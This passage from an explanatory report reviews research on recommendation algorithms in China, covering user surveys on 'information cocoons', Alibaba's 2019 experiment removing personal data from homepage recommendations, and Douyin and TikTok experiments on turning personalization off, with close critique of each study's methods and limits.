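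The button had mixed results. One participant found that the app stopped recommending closely related content "but continued to suggest somewhat related items", so they used the button less. Two said they had to press it several times before similar content became much rarer. One of them had to reject related posts repeatedly after watching a single long video to the end. One would expect this if an app keeps learning from behavior while the user tries to correct it.

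Many participants preferred to influence what the app showed them through their behavior. Twenty deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, and 19 searched for something new. Participants relied on such behavior in 24 of the 29 instances where they wanted more variety. They mostly used buttons to remove offensive or low-quality content. This makes sense because a "not interested" button lets users remove a topic but not request a new one.

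Searching did not always change the recommendations either. A fan of the anime series *Haikyuu!!* moved on to another series and searched for it, but the app kept recommending *Haikyuu!!*. Another participant talked loudly about certain topics in the hope that the app would overhear. Douyin's denial that it spies on users might discourage people who believe it from trying this.

The interviews are good evidence of what people try and why they give up, but weaker evidence of what works, because the researchers relied on participants' impressions and did not measure the feeds. A feed might change because someone used the button or because a topic had become less popular.

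### Does transparency weaken information cocoons?

In *解构"信息茧房"* (2026), Qu and Xu surveyed users of recommendation apps in August 2024 and analyzed 509 valid responses. They measured perceived transparency with statements such as "I understand how these apps decide what to show me", and information cocoons with statements such as "I rarely see information online that conflicts with my beliefs". Respondents rated each statement on a seven-point scale.

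People who found the apps more transparent reported weaker information cocoons. In Qu and Xu's model, a one-point increase in perceived transparency goes with a score about 0.15 points lower on the cocoon scale. They proposed that transparency makes people less biased and more active in seeking information, which broadens what they see, but these steps account for only about 12 percent of the association. The simple correlation is −0.23, so perceived transparency explains about 5 percent of the variation in reported cocoons. People who found the apps more personalized reported stronger cocoons, and this association was larger.

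This does not show that disclosure weakens cocoons. Qu and Xu asked everyone once, at the same time, and they acknowledge that their data can show only correlation. People who read widely may come across articles about algorithms and so feel that they understand them, in which case the broad reading comes first. Education could also produce both. Qu and Xu tested a rival model, which fitted less well, but it only rearranged the intermediate steps, so it did not test whether weaker cocoons lead people to see the apps as more transparent.

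The survey also measured how transparent respondents felt the apps were, which need not depend on whether they had read a disclosure such as Diantao's notice. Douyin's website did not yet exist at the time of the survey. According to the percentiles Qu and Xu report, the median score for perceived transparency was 2.25 out of 7, and 95 percent of respondents scored 2.75 or lower. More than two years after the Provisions took effect, almost everyone in the sample still found the apps opaque, so the survey provides little evidence about what would happen if apps became much clearer.

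Qu and Xu recommend testing measures of this kind in online experiments. A platform could show a random half of its users why it recommended each video, with a button to change the reason. It could then compare the range of videos that the two halves watch over the following months.

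## What happens when personalization is turned off?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed personalization or paid people to do without it. The largest took place on Alibaba's shopping platform on an ordinary day in summer 2019, more than two years before the Provisions took effect. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2020) studied how a strict data law might affect online shopping. They selected 555,800 customers who had opened the homepage and, for a random half, stopped the recommendation algorithm from using personal data.

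### A day on Alibaba without personal data

Alibaba's homepage algorithm normally uses data about products, merchants and the customer, including the customer's past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the treatment group it had only the product and merchant data, so it recommended whatever was popular. Search worked as before for everyone.

*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, a companion paper by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, gives per-customer averages for the same customers. The last column below combines the paper's averages for the two channels.

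| Treatment group compared with control group | Homepage recommendations | Search | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | −33.4% | +7.1% | −12.9% |
| Clicks | −83.6% | +6.3% | −40.2% |
| Orders | −85.9% | +7.1% | −9.0% |
| Value of purchases | −81.1% | +6.4% | −5.0% |

The 81 percent decline applies only to purchases made through homepage recommendations, which in the control group made up 13 percent of the value of everything customers bought through recommendations and search. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), the business school's news item about the research, omits this base when it describes "a whopping 81% decline in purchases", which makes the figure easy to misread. Losing 81 percent of that 13 percent removes about 10.6 points, and extra purchases through search add back about 5.6, leaving a fall of 5 percent.

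Even the 5 percent fall in combined spending is uncertain, because a few large purchases can move an average a lot. The true fall could plausibly be anything from zero to about 11 percent, and the rise in search spending is significant only at the 10 percent level. The 9 percent fall in orders is more precise. Neither figure covers purchases by other routes or on later days, when some customers may have bought what they had failed to find.

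Customers mostly used search to replace what they missed. In the category a customer had clicked on most over the previous month, recommendations usually fell by about 92 percent and search views rose by 10 percent. In categories that interested them less, recommendations fell just as steeply, but customers did not search more.

Small and medium-sized sellers lost the most. The value of their sales fell by 90 percent, compared with 79 percent for leading sellers, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches. These must also be homepage figures, since the overall fall of 81 percent lies between them. USC Marshall's statement that the change did not significantly affect large merchants is hard to reconcile with a 79 percent loss. Large sellers did lose less exposure, with page views falling by 27 percent, compared with 54 percent for the smaller ones.

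Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns, according to USC Marshall. CKGSB also includes people with low purchasing power among the most affected. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better, perhaps because they knew what to search for.

With personalization off, the treatment group saw a much narrower range of products on the homepage. The number of different products shown across the group fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 accounted for about 90 percent of views. Judging from Yuan and colleagues' averages, furniture and groceries, which on this platform include pillows, tableware and garbage bags, rose from 13 percent of the products a customer saw on the homepage to about 83 percent, while clothes almost disappeared. Switching off personalization would therefore have been a poor way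 to escape an information cocoon on this homepage.

People also responded to what the page showed them. Searches for furniture and groceries rose by 26 percent, and even customers with little previous interest in them searched more. The page therefore still influenced customers after their personal data was removed, but the influence was now the same for nearly everyone.

The treatment resembles the first design in Article 17, a recommender that runs without personal data. But it lasted one day, covered only the homepage, and applied to customers who had not asked for it. Four of the 2020 paper's five authors worked at Alibaba, which had an interest in showing that data restrictions are costly. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two homepages fair, but the experiment cannot show whether Alibaba could have built a better homepage without personal data.

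### Four weeks logged out of Douyin

Some of the Peking University researchers who tested messages about Douyin's off switch ran an earlier experiment in 2022. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) describes a plan for three groups of 75 people, recruited from universities and the general population. From 31 May to 26 June, one group was to log out of Douyin, another was to stop using it, and a control group carried on as usual.

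*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, an early abstract, reports that after the four weeks, people who had logged out used Douyin less than the control group, rated their work or study efficiency higher and viewed the app more negatively. People who had given up Douyin altogether did not significantly change their use afterwards, and their mental health was worse. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or in how polarized their opinions were.

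Surprisingly, using Douyin without personalization had a more lasting effect than not using it at all. The researchers explain this with a model of habit formation. People who kept opening the app may have learned that it was no longer very rewarding, while people who stayed away still remembered it as rewarding.

The lack of change in cognitive ability and polarization is weak evidence that personalization does not affect them. With 75 people per group, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was about 2.8 × √(2/75) ≈ 0.46 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier scores. An effect half that size would probably have gone unnoticed. The researchers also registered the experiment on 24 July, four weeks after the intervention ended, so the registration does not show which outcomes they chose in advance.

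The latest abstract, on the website of Yu, one of the researchers, sounds more positive, reporting that doing without personalized content "bolstered cognitive competence". In their plan for the repeat experiment, Gao and colleagues define an index of cognitive competence that combines people's ratings of their own efficiency with two tests, completing visual patterns and naming the color of a word while ignoring its meaning. If the paper uses the same index, higher self-ratings alone could have raised it, even if people didn't become better at thinking. That would fit the earlier report of better self-rated efficiency and unchanged cognitive ability.

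Neither abstract gives the size of any effect, so it is unclear whether people used Douyin a few minutes or an hour less each day.

*A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) describes a larger repeat, with a target of 750 people, 250 in each group, and an intervention running from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. A program checked participants' online status eight times a day, and participants uploaded weekly screenshots of their screen time. Those in the two treatment groups earned an extra 10 yuan for each week they followed the instructions. Monitoring was to continue for four more weeks.

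With 250 people per group, the repeat could detect differences of about 0.25 standard deviations. Its results do not appear to be public. The latest abstract probably reports the 2022 data, because it describes a single experiment and the researchers were already citing a 2024 version of the paper.

### Logging out is not the off switch

In both experiments, the researchers removed personalization by having people log out. Participants in the repeat experiment could still watch Douyin as guests. Someone who uses the off switch stays logged in and keeps the people they follow, their saved videos and their messages. A guest presumably loses most of these. Some of the fall in use could therefore come from losing contact with friends or favorite creators, which would make the effect of logging out larger than the effect of the switch.

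Logging out may also leave some personalization in place. In the registrations, the algorithm is assumed to stop working for guests, but an app can in principle recommend videos based on what someone has just watched on the same phone. If Douyin does this, the experiments compared strong with weaker personalization.

The effect after the four weeks is even harder to interpret. Some participants may never have logged back in, perhaps because doing so was a nuisance. If so, their account status would suggest that they had left Douyin even if they were still watching as guests. Screenshots of screen time would reveal guest viewing, but it is unclear from the abstracts which measure the result is based on.

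Another possibility is that Douyin's recommendations were worse when people returned, because the app had learned nothing about their accounts for a month. The researchers evidently considered this, since in the repeat study they ask participants whether the recommendations had become less engaging. The off switch might not cause this problem, because Article 17 lets a platform keep collecting data after an opt-out. However, people who stopped using Douyin also left a month-long gap in their data, and their use did not stay lower, so outdated recommendations are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

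Users in the 2025 information trial were nevertheless told, based on this research, that switching off personalization can help curb overuse. That may well be true, but findings about logging out are indirect evidence for it.

### Studies of people who switched off

In a study closer to ordinary use of the switch, Wang and colleagues followed 53 long-term social media users for three days after personalized content had been turned off, questioning them during the day and also interviewing them. Participants found the information poorer and more repetitive. They felt anxious and worn out, became less absorbed in the app and were less inclined to keep using it. Xiong Jie had noticed similar repetition on Zhihu.

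Three days may be enough to notice that a feed is worse but not to get used to it. Wang and colleagues compare the reaction to withdrawal, which would normally fade. The study's abstract mentions no control group, and being asked repeatedly about anxiety may make people more aware of it. The researchers also measured whether people intended to continue, not whether they left.

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) tested whether recommendations make young people less patient. They asked students to switch off recommendations in their short-video apps. About 300 were to take part in a laboratory experiment at two Chinese universities, watching videos for a fixed time and then answering questions about patience. About 200 more were to join a four-week experiment at two universities, in which a third would switch recommendations off and the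 rest would keep the default settings.

In the four-week experiment, students repeatedly did a standard test of patience in which people divide money between an earlier and a later payment, usually with a bonus for waiting. Leaving more for later counts as more patient. Gong and colleagues report that switching off recommendations increased patience, but only among men. They attribute the difference to men's preference for highly stimulating videos.

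In the laboratory study, everyone watched for the same length of time, so watching less cannot explain the effect, but the effect could be a passing mood. The four-week study was long enough for a more lasting change to develop, but students who switched off personalization may also have spent less time on the apps, which could itself affect patience.

The difference between men and women needs more caution. If 200 students took part in the four-week experiment, about 67 switched personalization off, and perhaps half were men. The researchers registered the study in May 2025, two years after it ended, and the registration gives no effect sizes. The study began in April 2021, before the Provisions required an off switch, so the first participants may have used different controls from those in today's apps. *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, registered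 in October 2025, describes a further study by researchers in China and Canada that was due to finish in March 2026. No results are known.

Two European studies of TikTok, Douyin's international counterpart, are useful for comparison. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 people spent a week with their usual feed and then a week with a less personalized one. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and controlled their use better, but also enjoyed it less. Everyone had the personalized week first, so some of the change may come from taking part in a study about their TikTok use.

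*What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 people in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act also lets users turn personalization off. Doing so reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or political polarization. The sample was much larger than in the 2022 Douyin experiment, so the 2025 finding on polarization carries more weight, although two weeks is a short time for political attitudes to change.

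### A worse feed as a benefit and a cost

In the short-video studies, people fairly consistently use an app less without personalization, probably largely because the feed is less enjoyable. A duller feed may therefore be both the main benefit of switching personalization off, for users who want to spend less time on Douyin, and the main drawback, for those who only want privacy.

It also gives people a reason to turn personalization back on. In their registration of the 2025 information trial, Gao and colleagues suggest that users may switch back because they give too much weight to immediate enjoyment, even though they want to cut down, or because they misjudged how the new feed would feel. Someone who turns personalization off on Sunday night after three hours of videos may want it back during a long train ride on Monday.

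The balance looks worse for shopping, since few people want a shopping app to be less interesting. But some people, including several of Wei and Yan's respondents, do want to buy less, and for them a fall in purchases would be a success. In the Alibaba experiment, every lost purchase is treated as a failure to match a customer with a product, whether the customer needed the product or would have regretted buying it.

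None of these experiments measured what happens to people who choose to turn personalization off. Suppose that, without personalization, 10 users in 100 would each gain 3 points of satisfaction and the other 90 would each lose 1. An experiment that imposes the change on everyone would measure an average loss of 0.6 points. If only the 10 who benefit use the switch, they gain an average of 3 points. The Alibaba figures are averages across users who had the change imposed on them, so they may greatly overstate how much people who opt out would lose.

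The experiments could also overstate the benefits of a switch that users can reverse whenever they like. People who choose to switch off may be heavy users who find a dull feed especially hard to bear, or they may be wrong about what they will like. The Douyin participants were also paid to persist for four weeks. Without the payment, many might have switched back after a day, before any new habit could form.

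Another problem is that every study compares personalization with whatever feed the platform supplied instead. That feed can be bad because good recommendations need personal data, or because the company put little work into it. Alibaba's homepage of household goods suggests that design matters. Even without personal data, a shop could limit how often any one product appears, reserve space for small sellers or let customers pick a category for that visit, which might prevent some of the damage to niche sellers. People may also find a feed dull because of the official content that platforms must promote, rather than the lack of personal data.

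An experiment to separate the two causes would need at least three groups. One would get the personalized feed, one the platform's existing non-personalized feed, and one the best feed an independent team could build without personal data. The gap between the two non-personalized feeds would measure the effect of neglect or deliberate degradation. The gap between the personalized feed and the independent team's feed would be closer to the real value of personalization. Outside researchers cannot easily run this experiment because they would need the platform's catalog and control over what users see. People who want the switch to curb overuse might also not welcome a better non-personalized feed, since it could keep users watching longer.
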